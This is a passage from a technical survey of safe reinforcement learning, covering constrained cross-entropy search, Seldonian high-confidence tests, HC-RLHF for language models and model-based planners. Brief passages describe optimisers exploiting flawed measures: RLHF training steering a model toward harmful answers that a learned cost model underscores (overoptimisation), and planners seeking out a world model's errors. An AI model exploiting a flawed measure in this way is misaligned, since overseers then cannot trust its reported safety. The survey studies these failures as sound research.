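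Larger batches do not help, because the number of elites grows in proportion to the batch size. A big enough batch would contain a feasible candidate, but one feasible elite among billions hardly moves the average. A wider starting distribution does help. With a standard deviation of 5, about 8% of the candidates are feasible, the elites come from both valleys, and a full step moves the mean from 0 to about 5.2, past the ridge at 3. Whether the search finds the feasible valley thus depends on the starting distribution, which the theorems do not specify and the designer must choose.

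The example fixes the standard deviation because the theorems would not cover it otherwise. Elites between −0.25 and 0.25 have a standard deviation of about 0.15, so fully refitting the standard deviation would shrink it from 1 to 0.15, and the next refit would shrink it again. No distribution with a nonzero standard deviation would then be an equilibrium, and the theorems' premises exclude distributions with zero standard deviation. This is a problem because an optimiser is supposed to concentrate on one good policy. *Cross-Entropy method* uses simple counterexamples to argue that the classical method needs a family of distributions that can come arbitrarily close to one concentrated on the optimum.

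The reward phase does not guarantee feasibility either, because it requires only a share ρ of policies to be feasible. With ρ = 0.2, an equilibrium could in principle produce infeasible policies up to 80% of the time. One of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Wen and Topcu's paper summarised the result as almost sure convergence to a feasible local maximum, which is more than the theorems establish.

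A search can have a stronger guarantee if it starts from a feasible policy. The algorithm in *A Globally Convergent Evolutionary Strategy for Stochastic Constrained Optimization* (Diouane, Lucchi and Patil, 2022) starts from a policy whose estimated cost is within the limit, up to a small tolerance. In each round it samples nearby candidates and combines the best into one trial step. It accepts the step only if the estimated cost stays within the tolerance and the objective improves by a set minimum. Otherwise it keeps the current policy and tries a shorter step, and the tolerance shrinks with it.

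They prove that the algorithm, which uses only noisy estimates, converges to a stationary point, where no small change brings a first-order improvement. The proof requires a smooth objective and estimates that become more accurate as the steps shrink. In the two-valley example, this search could not get stuck at the bottom of the left valley because it could not start there. Wen and Topcu's method is meant for searches without a feasible start, so the two results are not directly comparable.

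### The search itself is not safe

The constrained cross-entropy method identifies infeasible policies by running them, and the theorems do not limit the harm this causes during the search. Suppose each iteration draws 100 candidates, runs each for 10 rollouts and uses ρ = 0.2. The search ranks by cost while fewer than 20 candidates are feasible, so more than 800 of the 1,000 rollouts in each of those iterations use infeasible policies. When 20 candidates are feasible, it switches to ranking by reward, but 800 rollouts still use infeasible policies.

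On a physical robot, this could cause hundreds of collisions. Ghavamzadeh and co-authors try to avoid such harm with gradient-based algorithms that project each policy update or action onto a feasible set.

### The navigation experiments

Wen and Topcu tested the method on a simulated robot that moves in the plane and controls its forward and turning speeds. The robot does not know its position. It senses the direction of the goal and whether each of 60 points around it lies in the goal region, the bad region or neither. This gives the small policy network 62 inputs. Each rollout lasts 30 steps. Wen's dissertation adds that ρ was 0.2 and that each candidate ran for 10 rollouts.

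The four experiments combined two objectives with four constraints. The thresholds were negative because the cost counted successes as −1, so they amount to minimum success rates:

| Experiment | Objective | Constraint | What depends on the whole history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 for each step in the goal region, and up to 4 for each step in a certain strip of the map | reach the goal, and stay there, in at least half of rollouts | nothing |
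| 2 | 30 times the smallest distance to the bad region during the rollout | visit the goal in at least half of rollouts | objective and constraint |
| 3 | as in experiment 2 | spend at least 5 steps in the goal on average | objective |
| 4 | as in experiment 1 | visit the goal and never enter the bad region, in at least half of rollouts | constraint |

Only the fourth constraint concerns safety in the ordinary sense. The other three require the robot to reach the goal, and in experiments 2 and 3 the objective keeps it away from the bad region. The mathematics is the same, but the experiments provide less evidence about avoiding harm than the paper's title suggests.

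The first experiments compared the rule with two gradient methods. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits how far the policy can change in one update and ignores constraints. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) builds the constraint into each update. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), which introduced CPO, proves that an idealised update improves the reward and satisfies the constraint. The practical algorithm approximates that update and, according to the paper, satisfies the constraint approximately.

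The constrained cross-entropy method started from random infeasible policies and ended with feasible ones in all four experiments. TRPO, which optimised only the objective, did not satisfy the constraints. CPO either needed many more rollouts to find a feasible policy or converged to an infeasible one, especially when the constraint depended on the whole history.

CPO is meant for costs that add up step by step and for feasible starting policies. Experiment 1 has such a cost, so Wen and Topcu repeated it from feasible starts. CPO quickly left the feasible region and then followed much the same path as before. The constrained cross-entropy method also left the region early in the search, but it returned much faster than it had found the region from an infeasible start. It probably left partly because many policies sampled at random around a feasible one are infeasible.

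Wen and Topcu suggest that errors in estimating gradients and second derivatives explain CPO's behaviour. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) describes a related weakness in earlier methods, where the small optimisation problem solved at each update can become infeasible. Its algorithm improves the reward and uses projections to restore the constraint, which keeps that problem solvable.

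In experiment 4, Wen and Topcu also ran TRPO on the reward minus 100 times the cost. The resulting policies were either infeasible or far inside the limit, and the constrained cross-entropy method earned a higher reward than every feasible policy that TRPO or CPO found. Both outcomes are unsurprising because the penalty still rewards success beyond the required rate. Raising the success rate from one half to certainty adds 50 points to the score, although the constraint requires only one half. Wen and Topcu chose 100 because it produced a wide range of behaviours. They did not report a search for the best weight, so the experiment illustrates the difficulty of using a fixed penalty but does not show how well a tuned one would do.

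The results are encouraging but limited. Each experiment had five repeats, and even five successes would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45% at the usual 95% level. TRPO and CPO used the software library's default values for all but a few settings. Their curves show one policy, while those for the constrained cross-entropy method show the average over all the policies in the current batch. An average success rate of 60% could mean that every policy succeeds 60% of the time, or that 60% of the policies always succeed and the rest never do.

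### What the reviewers objected to, and what came later

Two of the three reviewers complained that the experiments covered a single task, and one of them asked for results on the simulated-robot benchmarks from the CPO paper. Wen and Topcu added one example, a linear-quadratic control problem, to the version they published in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2021, and reported that the search reached the global optimum "with high probability". They did not include the CPO benchmarks.

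In the added problem, which Wen's dissertation describes in detail, a controller has 20 steps to bring a simple two-variable system to rest while keeping its input between −0.2 and 0.2. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the true optimum for comparison. Wen ran the search 50 times for each of four network designs. It converged every time, but the quality of the result depended heavily on the network. With one hidden layer of 2 units, the learned controllers came within 0.0001 of the optimal score. With one hidden layer of 50 units, feasible solutions were harder to find, and the worst runs fell short of the optimal score of roughly 3.8 by about that same amount.

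The number of parameters does not explain the difference. A network with two hidden layers of 10 units each has 130 weights, nearly as many as the 150 in the 50-unit network, but it did almost as well as the smallest network. It would be hard to predict from these results how the method behaves on networks with thousands of weights.

The most pointed objection was that the gain over CPO might come mainly from sampling itself rather than from the selection rule. The reviewer proposed testing this by adding a slowly adjusted Lagrangian multiplier to the ordinary cross-entropy method, which would keep the sampler the same and change only how it handles the constraint. Neither the dissertation nor the abstract of the journal version reports such a test.

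Later work on planning provides part of the answer. Liu and colleagues compared filtering with a cost penalty, using the same learned model. Roldan Sanchez and colleagues compared the constrained rule with fixed penalties, using the same sampler, on a task in which a robot pushes a block to a goal while staying in a lane and out of a forbidden zone. With the rule, the robot was in the forbidden zone for 0.4% of the steps and outside the lane for 0.2%. With a single penalty weight for both constraints, it was in the forbidden zone for 19.5% and outside the lane for 15.3%. The block ended up about equally close to the goal, on average 21 pixels away with the rule and 17 with the penalty, and both averages varied widely between runs.

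This is good evidence that the selection rule itself contributes to the result, at least when a plan can satisfy both constraints. In a second task, the robot could not reach the goal without violating one of the constraints. The search using the rule satisfied both and never reached the goal in 20 runs, while the penalised search reached the goal in every run but always crossed the forbidden zone. However, the candidates in these tests were short action sequences, not policy networks, and the penalty weights stayed fixed during the search, so the tests do not show how an adaptive multiplier would have performed on Wen and Topcu's problem.

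Another reviewer asked how the method scales. Wen and Topcu suggested using it inside a hierarchy, where a high-level policy sets intermediate goals and the search trains only a smaller low-level policy for each goal. They also hoped to reuse old rollouts to judge new candidates. *Data Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* pursues this second idea by adapting the cross-entropy method to learn from data that other policies collected, and tests it on benchmark problems. *Constrained Differentiable Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* extends the range of tasks to Safety Gym simulations and energy use in buildings, though again for planning.

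The last question was whether the method extends to tasks with no fixed end. The dissertation still assumes rollouts of a fixed length, and the estimates depend on this assumption because the search scores a candidate only after complete rollouts.

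## When a candidate only appears to meet the threshold

The constrained cross-entropy method estimates each candidate's cost from a limited number of rollouts and compares that estimate with the threshold. Wen and Topcu ran each candidate ten times in their navigation experiments, where the robot usually had to succeed in at least half of its rollouts. A policy with a true success rate of 40% succeeds in five or more of ten rollouts about 37% of the time, and the method then treats it as feasible.

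### Why lucky candidates pass

Suppose a policy is feasible if the probability of an accident in a rollout is at most 5%. The search draws 100 candidates and tests each in 100 rollouts. Every candidate has a true accident probability of 6%, so none is feasible. A candidate still passes if five or fewer of its rollouts contain an accident, which has a probability of 44%. About 44 of the 100 candidates pass, with an average observed accident rate of 3.9%. In almost four out of five such searches, at least one candidate has an accident in no more than one rollout and looks very safe.

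Each risk estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing among them introduces bias because the choice favours estimates that understate the risk. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for an agent that picks the most heavily optimised candidate that still looks safe.

More rollouts reduce the problem for candidates well above the threshold. With 1,000 rollouts each, only about 10 of the 100 would pass. But a candidate with a true rate of 5.1% would still pass nearly half the time.

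Ranking by reward worsens the problem if risky policies earn more. Suppose 50 candidates have an accident rate of 3% and a reward of 10, and the other 50 have a rate of 6% and a reward of 12. With 100 rollouts each, about 46 of the safe candidates and 22 of the unsafe ones pass. Because the unsafe ones have higher rewards, an elite set of ten would contain only unsafe policies.

The error does not average out over later iterations either. Suppose the search has moved entirely to policies with a 6% accident rate, and ρ is 0.2. Each new batch of 100 appears to contain about 44 feasible candidates, more than the 20 required, so the search keeps ranking by reward. It would usually go back to ranking by cost only once the true rate reached nearly 8%, so the noise has in effect raised the 5% limit to that level. Wen and Topcu's convergence proof does not cover this error because it assumes exact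 costs.

### Testing on fresh rollouts

The standard remedy is to choose a candidate using one set of rollouts and test it on another. Because the second set did not influence the choice, a policy with a true rate of 6% that showed 1% on the first set will tend to show about 6% on the second.

Fresh data removes the selection bias but not the noise. If the test only requires an observed rate of at most 5% in 100 new rollouts, the same policy passes 44% of the time. The test therefore needs a margin, which Hoeffding's inequality provides for any cost that lies between known limits a and b. With m rollouts and a confidence of 1 − δ, the true average is at most:

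observed average + (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

For accidents, b − a is 1. Certifying a limit of 5% at 95% confidence from an observed rate of 3% requires a margin of at most 0.02, which takes ln(20) / (2 × 0.02²) ≈ 3,745 rollouts.

If the designer tests 100 candidates and wants all 100 bounds to hold at once, the Bonferroni correction allows each bound a failure probability of only 0.05/100. This raises the number to 9,502.

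| Observed accident rate | Candidates covered | Bound | Fresh rollouts per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 | Hoeffding | 3,745 |
| 3% | 100 | Hoeffding | 9,502 |
| 4% | 1 | Hoeffding | 14,979 |
| 0% | 1 | Hoeffding | 600 |
| 0% | 1 | exact binomial | 59 |
| 0% | 100 | exact binomial | 149 |

The correction raises the number of rollouts needed per candidate from 3,745 to 9,502. In a simulator, each candidate needs its own rollouts, so testing all 100 takes 950,200, while choosing one candidate first and testing only that one takes 3,745. If the designer can estimate every candidate's cost from the same recorded data, 9,502 rollouts are enough for all 100.

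Hoeffding's inequality requires many rollouts because it holds for any bounded cost. If each rollout either contains an accident or doesn't, the exact binomial bound is much tighter. A policy with a 5% accident rate completes 59 rollouts without an accident only 4.8% of the time, so 59 accident-free rollouts are enough to show with 95% confidence that a single candidate's accident rate is below 5%. If the observed rate is 3%, 400 rollouts are enough.

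The 59-rollout test takes little compute, but it is hard to pass. A policy with a true rate of 3% is feasible but passes only 17% of the time. The chance of passing is 55% at a true rate of 1% and 94% at 0.1%.

The same kind of guarantee can include the reward. *SMC-ES* (2026) searches for a policy and a minimum reward such that, with confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a run violates the safety constraints or earns less than the minimum is at most ε.

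The table also shows that the number of rollouts needed rises steeply near the threshold, roughly quadrupling when the distance between the observed rate and the limit halves. Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, prove a similar result for finding the best feasible option when the rewards are known and each test of the constraint is noisy. Their example is a manufacturer who wants the lowest-calorie cookie that at least 95% of customers like. The calories are easy to calculate, but each recipe needs a customer trial.

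Their algorithm saves trials by testing only to learn about recipes that might still be the best feasible one. A recipe that is almost certainly disliked needs no more trials, nor does one with more calories than a recipe that has already qualified. The algorithm works in rounds and chooses each round's tests before the round starts. Choosing each test based on all earlier results would require confidence intervals wider by a factor of about √d in their linear setting, where d is the number of features that describe an option.

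Candidates near the threshold are the hardest to certify, and the constrained cross-entropy method produces such candidates when policies with higher reward are also less safe, because its reward phase then pushes the search towards the threshold. A designer can avoid this by searching with a stricter threshold than the one in the final test, for example 3% instead of 5%, though this gives up some reward.

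### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned the separation of choice and test into a general framework. They call algorithms that follow it Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. The user defines a function g that is positive when a solution behaves undesirably. An algorithm a that learns from data D must then satisfy:

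Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability comes from the randomness in the data, since a finished policy either meets the limit or does not. With δ = 0.05, if someone collected many data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return an unsafe policy. The accident limit is a separate number inside g and could be 5% or 0.1%.

Their regression algorithms work in three steps.

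1. Split the data at random. One part, 20% in their case, is for choosing a candidate and the other 80% is for testing it.
2. Select the candidate that should perform best among those likely to pass the test. This prediction takes account of how much test data there is. One version doubles the usual margin, because a candidate tends to look better on the data used to choose it.
3. Compute an upper bound on g from the test data. If the bound is at or below 0, return the candidate. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

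The third answer makes the guarantee possible with little data. It is harmless if a tolerable policy is already in use and can stay in place, but it helps little if the designer has no such policy. An algorithm that never finds a solution also satisfies the guarantee, so the failure rate has to be read alongside how often the algorithm returns a policy.

Thomas and colleagues measured how much more data a stricter guarantee requires on a synthetic problem, predicting job applicants' aptitude without favouring one of two groups. The algorithm needed about 300,000 data points to return a solution more often than not when it used Hoeffding's inequality, and about 10,000 when it used Student's t-test, which treats the sample average as normally distributed. They call the t-test version quasi-Seldonian because this assumption is reasonable but not exactly true. That version still kept the error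 rate below δ in this experiment.

### The insulin experiment

The framework's main test in reinforcement learning was on insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes. Thomas and colleagues used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Before each meal, a simulated adult injects a dose that depends on current blood sugar, the carbohydrates in the meal and two personal settings. A policy is a pair of values for these settings.

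A physician is assumed to have given a range for each setting, and every day the simulated patient used a random pair of values from these ranges. The reward penalised blood sugar away from a target of 108 mg/dL, with double weight on low values. The constraint was that the new policy must not cause more low blood sugar, which can lead to coma or death, than the original ranges did. The algorithm was allowed at most a 5% probability of violating this constraint.

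Because there were only 27 candidates, Thomas and colleagues skipped the split and tested them all on the same data with corrected bounds. The correction made the margins about 1.8 times as wide as for a single candidate. Each candidate was a smaller box covering a quarter of the original ranges, and its basic estimate was the average over the days whose settings fell inside the box, roughly one day in four. The algorithm kept only the candidates whose bounds ruled out an increase in low blood sugar, then returned the one with the highest estimated reward. This is a single round of filtering and ranking in which the filter uses a confidence bound instead of the raw estimate.

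They ran 200 trials with 5 days to a year of data and compared the algorithm with an unconstrained version that always returned the candidate with the highest estimated reward.

- The constrained algorithm sometimes returned a new policy after one month and always did after about five months. It never returned one that increased low blood sugar.
- The unconstrained version often increased low blood sugar when it had little data, although its reward penalised low blood sugar too.
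- After about 75 days, the unconstrained version was safe in roughly 95% of trials. The constrained one began to return new policies frequently at about the same point, so the guarantee caused little delay.

With 200 trials and no failures, the true failure rate is below about 1.5% at 95% confidence, which is strong evidence that it is within the 5% limit in this setting. The experiment used an approximate model of the patient to reduce noise in the estimates. Without that model, the algorithm sometimes made low blood sugar more common, though in well under 5% of trials.

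Repeats on ten simulated adults gave similar results. But each policy had only two parameters, and there were only 27 alternatives to consider. A neural network has far too many possible settings to test them all, and Thomas and colleagues recommend the split for such cases.

### A version for language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the split to language models in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Here the policy is the language model, and a rollout is one answer to a prompt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model using people's judgements of which of two answers is better.

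HC-RLHF builds on an earlier method, Safe RLHF, which separates helpfulness from harm. People compare pairs of answers twice, once for each quality. From these comparisons, one neural network, the reward model, learns to score helpfulness, and another, the cost model, learns to score harm. Safe RLHF then trains the language model to maximise the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a threshold τ.

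HC-RLHF adds a margin during training and a test afterwards. In training, the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay at or below τ. The margin is deliberately pessimistic, at four times the usual t-test margin for a training batch plus twice the margin for the final test. HC-RLHF trains with gradients and an adjustable multiplier instead of sampling candidate policies, so it shares only the later stages with the constrained cross-entropy method. After training, the model answers 4,000 held-out prompts, and the algorithm returns it only if a t-test shows with 90% confidence that its average cost is within the limit.

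To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 examples. All 30 models passed the test, and all were safe on a large separate data set. If the true failure rate were 10%, the highest the guarantee allows, 30 independent trials would all succeed only about 4% of the time. The resampled sets overlap, however, which weakens this calculation. Because the test never had to reject a model, the result is better evidence for the pessimistic training than for the test.

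They also compared the two methods at five thresholds on a model with 3 billion parameters, with one training run for each:

| Threshold τ (lower is stricter) | 0 | −4 | −7 | −9 | −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | safe | safe | safe | unsafe | unsafe |
| HC-RLHF | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The pattern is what the added margin should produce, but a single run per threshold can't show how often either method fails.

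A separate language model, GPT-4o mini, then judged answers from the 3-billion-parameter models to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF more helpful than Safe RLHF on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30. It rated HC-RLHF more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. The gain in helpfulness is surprising, because a stricter limit can only reduce the choice of policies. It probably came from how the training runs went, not from the limit.

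### When conditions change after the test

A statistical test covers only the conditions that produced the test data. HC-RLHF assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, though Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the mix may differ. Harmful requests can become more common, and people can rephrase them to avoid detection. The same limit applies to a robot tested in one building and to any candidate tested in a learned model that predicts the environment imperfectly.

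One solution is to make the threshold stricter to allow for the expected change. If no kind of situation becomes more than twice as common after the test, the accident rate can at most double. Certifying an accident rate of at most 2.5% in the test therefore certifies a rate of at most 5% afterward, but raises the number of accident-free rollouts needed from 59 to 119. Thomas and colleagues mention bounds that tolerate a limited shift as future work.

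Another approach is to test the policy under many conditions. *CORE-RL* (2026) treats a finished policy as a black box and evaluates it over a grid of altered environments in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. For each environment, it computes an exact binomial bound on reliability and a Hoeffding bound on performance. A Bonferroni correction makes all the bounds hold simultaneously with 90% confidence.

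Both replies require the designer to anticipate the change. They don't help much against people who search for prompts that make a model fail, because a prompt that was very rare in the test data may become thousands of times more common.

### When the test data is used again

The guarantee also assumes that the test data did not influence the candidate. A designer who receives "No Solution Found" will want to adjust something and try again. Thomas and colleagues point out that after k runs, the probability that at least one returned an unsafe solution can be as high as kδ. With δ = 0.05 and ten runs, that limit is 50%.

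This figure assumes that each run keeps its own guarantee. If the designer uses a failed test to improve the candidate and then repeats the test on the same data, the held-out set has become part of the new candidate's training data, so the original bound no longer applies.

The simplest solution is to collect new test data for each attempt and divide δ among the attempts, for example allowing an error probability of 0.025 for the first, 0.0125 for the second and so on. The total never exceeds 0.05, however many attempts there are. By the tenth attempt, certifying 5% from an observed 3% takes about 12,400 rollouts instead of 3,745. Thomas and colleagues also suggest confidence sequences, which are bounds that stay valid as data arrives, and the reusable holdout, which limits how much each test reveals about the data.

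Another way to reuse one data set is to test the candidates in a fixed order. The designer ranks them from cautious to ambitious before seeing the test data, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. This needs no correction, because an unsafe candidate can pass only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which happens with probability at most δ.

*Certified Safety Curation* (2026) uses such a sequence to decide how much recorded data to keep for safe offline reinforcement learning, which learns without new trials. With 200 calibration samples, some tasks never received a certificate. The paper also reports results for the same test at even odds (δ = 0.5), which kept more of the data but gave up the guarantee. The average cost rose on five of nine tasks, including a simulated hopping robot, where it went from 3.4 to 43.8. A designer who cannot get a certificate does better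 to relax the safety target openly, since the weaker target still comes with a guarantee.

Prinster and colleagues also order the candidates, starting from a policy already known to be safe. Each candidate may make an action at most β times as likely as the safe policy does, so a larger β allows more ambitious behaviour. The method selects the largest β whose candidate, along with every more cautious one evaluated, stays within the limit, with an added safety margin. It therefore cannot select an ambitious candidate on one lucky estimate if a more cautious one has failed. The guarantee limits the expected risk, which is weaker than limiting the risk with 95% confidence. The method also needs a safe policy to start from, unlike Wen and Topcu's.

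### When the cost measure misses the harm

Every test so far compares a number with a limit, and the number may leave out part of the harm. In the insulin experiment, the constraint covered only low blood sugar. The new policies met it but increased the time the patient spent with high blood sugar, which does long-term damage.

Thomas and colleagues then ran 32 trials with a constraint on high blood sugar instead. The algorithm returned "No Solution Found" every time. This was correct, because each of the 27 candidates either increased high blood sugar or lowered the reward. The framework can enforce a constraint that the user has thought of, but Thomas and colleagues say it does not address behaviour the user never considered.

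A learned cost measure adds unintended errors. HC-RLHF uses the same cost model in training and in the final test. If that model gives low scores to a certain kind of harmful answer, training can steer the language model towards such answers, and the test will pass them. Using held-out prompts does not help, because the error is in the scoring. Chittepu and colleagues describe a known form of this problem in reward models, called overoptimisation, where the learned score keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. Similarly, a learned cost score can keep falling while the answers get worse.

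The threshold is also less meaningful than it looks, because a model that is "safe at τ = 0" has a low average score on a scale whose zero point is partly arbitrary. The cost model learns only from comparisons, and the probability that one answer is more harmful than another depends on the difference between their scores. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well, so nothing in this training ties a score of 0 to the boundary between harmless and harmful. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF leaves them out.

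The best available reply is to test with a different measure from the one used in training. The judgements by GPT-4o mini are a step in this direction, but they only compare two models and do not certify either one against a limit. People could also label the test answers directly. By the exact binomial bound, 59 answers with none harmful are enough to certify a harmful rate below 5%, and 2,995 are enough for 0.1%, which is still fewer than the 4,000 prompts in the HC-RLHF test. A learned cost model is hard to avoid in training, where a very large number of answers need scores, but a final test of this size could do without one. Human labels contain mistakes too, but the language model has not been trained to exploit them.

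## Filtering action plans in a learned model of the environment

Wen and Topcu's search has to run every candidate policy in the environment before it can reject any. Later researchers moved most of this trial and error into a learned model, usually a neural network trained on recorded steps to predict the next state, the reward and the cost. They also replaced the policies with plans, which are short sequences of actions. If the model is right, the search can reject a plan that would end in a collision after a little computation, without damaging anything.

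### How the planner chooses an action

The planner goes through four steps for every action the robot takes.

1. Draw N plans of H actions each from the sampling distribution. H is the planning horizon.
2. Predict each plan's reward and cost in the learned model, starting from the robot's current state.
3. Select the elites by the threshold rule, refit the distribution to them, and repeat for a few iterations.
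4. Take the first action of the resulting plan, observe the new state, and return to step 1.

Engineers call this loop model predictive control. It needs no trained policy, because the planner picks each action. Replanning also limits how much prediction errors accumulate. If the model's prediction of the robot's movement is off by 2 cm in the same direction at every step, the error reaches 16 cm by the end of an eight-step plan, but the next plan starts from a new observation.

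The planner that Liu and colleagues built in 2020 drew 500 plans per iteration, kept the 12 elites, looked 8 steps ahead and ran for at most 8 iterations. Choosing one action could take 500 plans × 8 steps × 8 iterations = 32,000 predicted steps. Searching for a plan is still easier than searching for a policy, because an eight-step plan for a robot with two controls has only 16 numbers, while the policy network in Wen and Topcu's navigation experiments had about 2,800 weights. The advantage shrinks as plans get longer and robots get more complicated. Maes and colleagues, whose 2026 planner refines 300 plans over 30 steps, warn that the cross-entropy method becomes harder to use as the action space grows.

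### Why the search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose the model places the edge of the stairwell 10 cm too far back in one corner. Plans that cut through this strip look safe and are shorter than the real detour, so they rank highest among the plans that appear feasible. The refit then concentrates the next batch on them. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) describes this as a general tendency of optimisers to find inputs where a learned model wrongly predicts high returns or complete safety. The problem is worst for a planner that learns from a fixed dataset, because no new experience corrects the mistake.

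Testing a policy in more real rollouts reduces the noise in the results, but running more simulated rollouts does not reduce model error, because they all use the same inaccurate model.

A common defence is to train several models and use their disagreement as a warning. The models tend to agree where they had plenty of data and to differ where they had little. Liu and colleagues trained four networks for one type of robot and five for another, each on 80% of the data. They averaged the predicted rewards over the networks but took the cost at each step from the worst one:

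predicted cost of a plan = Σ βᵗ × (highest cost that any network predicts at step t)

Each step counts as 1 if it violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, and β is a discount factor. The network with the worst prediction can differ from step to step. If one network predicts a violation only at step 2 and another only at step 5, both count toward the plan's total, although no single network predicts more than one.

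A plan is feasible if no network predicts a violation at any step. β therefore does not affect which plans pass, but it does affect how plans are ranked when every plan in the batch fails. Liu and colleagues set β to 0.4, which gives a violation at the first step a weight of 1 and violations at all seven later steps a combined weight of 0.67. This ranking favors plans that postpone the violation, which is sensible because the planner takes one action and then plans again.

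The worst-member rule catches a mistake only when the networks' predictions differ. If all the networks have learned the same wrong position for the edge of the stairwell, the plan passes the filter.

### Filtering compared with a penalty

Liu and colleagues tested the planner in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot drives to a goal that moves each time the robot reaches it. Each step in a hazard zone or in contact with a fragile vase counts as one violation. They compared the filter with two planners that used the same learned models but subtracted a large penalty from the reward for predicted violations. One ran the ordinary cross-entropy method, and the other picked the best of 5,000 random plans. The table gives the number of violations in the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs.

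| Task | Filter | Penalty, cross-entropy method | Penalty, random plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, level 1 | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, level 2 (more obstacles) | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car robot, level 1 | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car robot, level 2 (more obstacles) | 96 | 578 | 509 |

The filter had 3 to 15 times fewer violations than the same search with a penalty. Its reward was slightly lower, which Liu and colleagues consider reasonable because the quickest way to the goal is to ignore the obstacles.

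They attribute the difference to unsafe elites, which pull the penalised search towards a hazard, while the filtered search refits only to safe plans when it finds any. The table gives this some support, since in three of the four tasks, refining plans with a penalty led to more violations than picking from random plans without refinement.

But the explanation covers only some of the possible causes. If the penalty is large enough to rank every safe plan above every unsafe one, unsafe plans become elites only when fewer than 12 of the 500 are safe. If it is smaller, unsafe plans with high rewards can displace safe ones even when 12 or more are safe. Liu and colleagues say only that the penalty weight is large and report no search for the best value, so a better weight might have closed some of the gap.

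The learned model also greatly reduced the number of real steps needed for training. Liu and colleagues say that their planner needed 40 times fewer than TRPO-Lagrangian, a version of TRPO with an adjustable penalty, but their step counts give a factor of about 400. The planner converged after 10,000 steps, 5,000 of them random, while TRPO-Lagrangian needed about 4 million. Some of the difference may be due to the inputs, since the planner received the relative positions of objects instead of the standard simulated distance readings, which makes the environment easier to model.

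Even so, the robot broke the constraints 231 times on the harder Point task. The cost model can learn to recognize violations only from examples, and it has few at the start. Liu and colleagues accept these violations for tasks where they are undesirable but not disastrous, such as a picking robot squashing some tomatoes. For other tasks, they suggest collecting the unsafe examples in a simulator or from historical records.

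### Adding a margin for uncertainty

The worst-member rule has no dial for how cautious the planner should be. Ma and colleagues added one in 2021. Their method, called CAP, raises the predicted cost wherever the model is uncertain, and it rests on a bound for the harm that model error can do:

true cost of a policy ≤ expected sum, in the learned model, of c(s, a) + γ β u(s, a)

Here c(s, a) is the cost of taking action a in state s, and γ is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight. β is now a bound on the total future cost from any state. u(s, a) must be at least the distance between the model's prediction of the next state and the true distribution. If the right-hand side is within the threshold, the policy is feasible in the real environment, however wrong the model is elsewhere.

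The difficulty is to find such a u without knowing the truth. For an environment with a finite number of states and actions, Ma and colleagues prove that this formula works with probability 1 − δ:

u(s, a) = √( |S| / (8n) × ln(4 |S| |A| / δ) )

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and n is how often the data contains action a in state s. A slightly larger u makes every policy during training feasible with the same probability, so the agent can learn without ever running an infeasible policy.

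This margin is far too wide to use. Ma and colleagues tested their method on a grid with 64 states and 4 actions, collecting 15,000 steps, or about 59 per state-action pair. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives u ≈ 1.16, although the distance it is meant to bound cannot exceed 1. Reducing u to 0.1 would take about 7,900 visits to every pair. The bound also multiplies u by β, which can be as high as 100 when the cost per step is at most 1 and γ is 0.99. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting problem may have no solution.

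In practice they use κ × u, where u is a rough measure of uncertainty and κ sets the size of the margin. On the grid, u is 1/√n. For larger tasks, it comes from the spread of an ensemble's predictions. After each real rollout, they adjust κ:

new κ = old κ + α × (cost of the rollout − threshold)

With α = 0.01, a rollout whose cost is 10 above the threshold raises κ by 0.1, and one whose cost is 10 below lowers it by 0.1, to a minimum of 0. The rule resembles the multiplier update of Lagrangian methods, but κ changes the predicted cost rather than the reward.

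Over 100 random grids, the adjusted version never produced an infeasible policy in 30 rounds of training, while the version without a margin produced about 10 per grid. Both ended with nearly the same reward. These results do not confirm the theorem, because the experiment used a different margin. They also seem hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, which suggests that an infeasible first policy may explain an unusually high initial reward.

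For larger tasks, Ma and colleagues combined the margin with the constrained cross-entropy method. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner. Its cost is its speed, and the limit is 152, half the speed of an unconstrained expert. In Car-Racing, the planner receives an image of the track from above, and each step in which a wheel skids adds 1 to the cost, which has a limit of 0. Training lasted 100 rollouts for HalfCheetah and 200 for Car-Racing. Reward and cost in the table are averages over the last ten rollouts, and "over" is the number of training rollouts that exceeded the limit.

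| Margin κ | HalfCheetah: reward | Cost (limit 152) | Over (of 100) | Car-Racing: reward | Cost (limit 0) | Over (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
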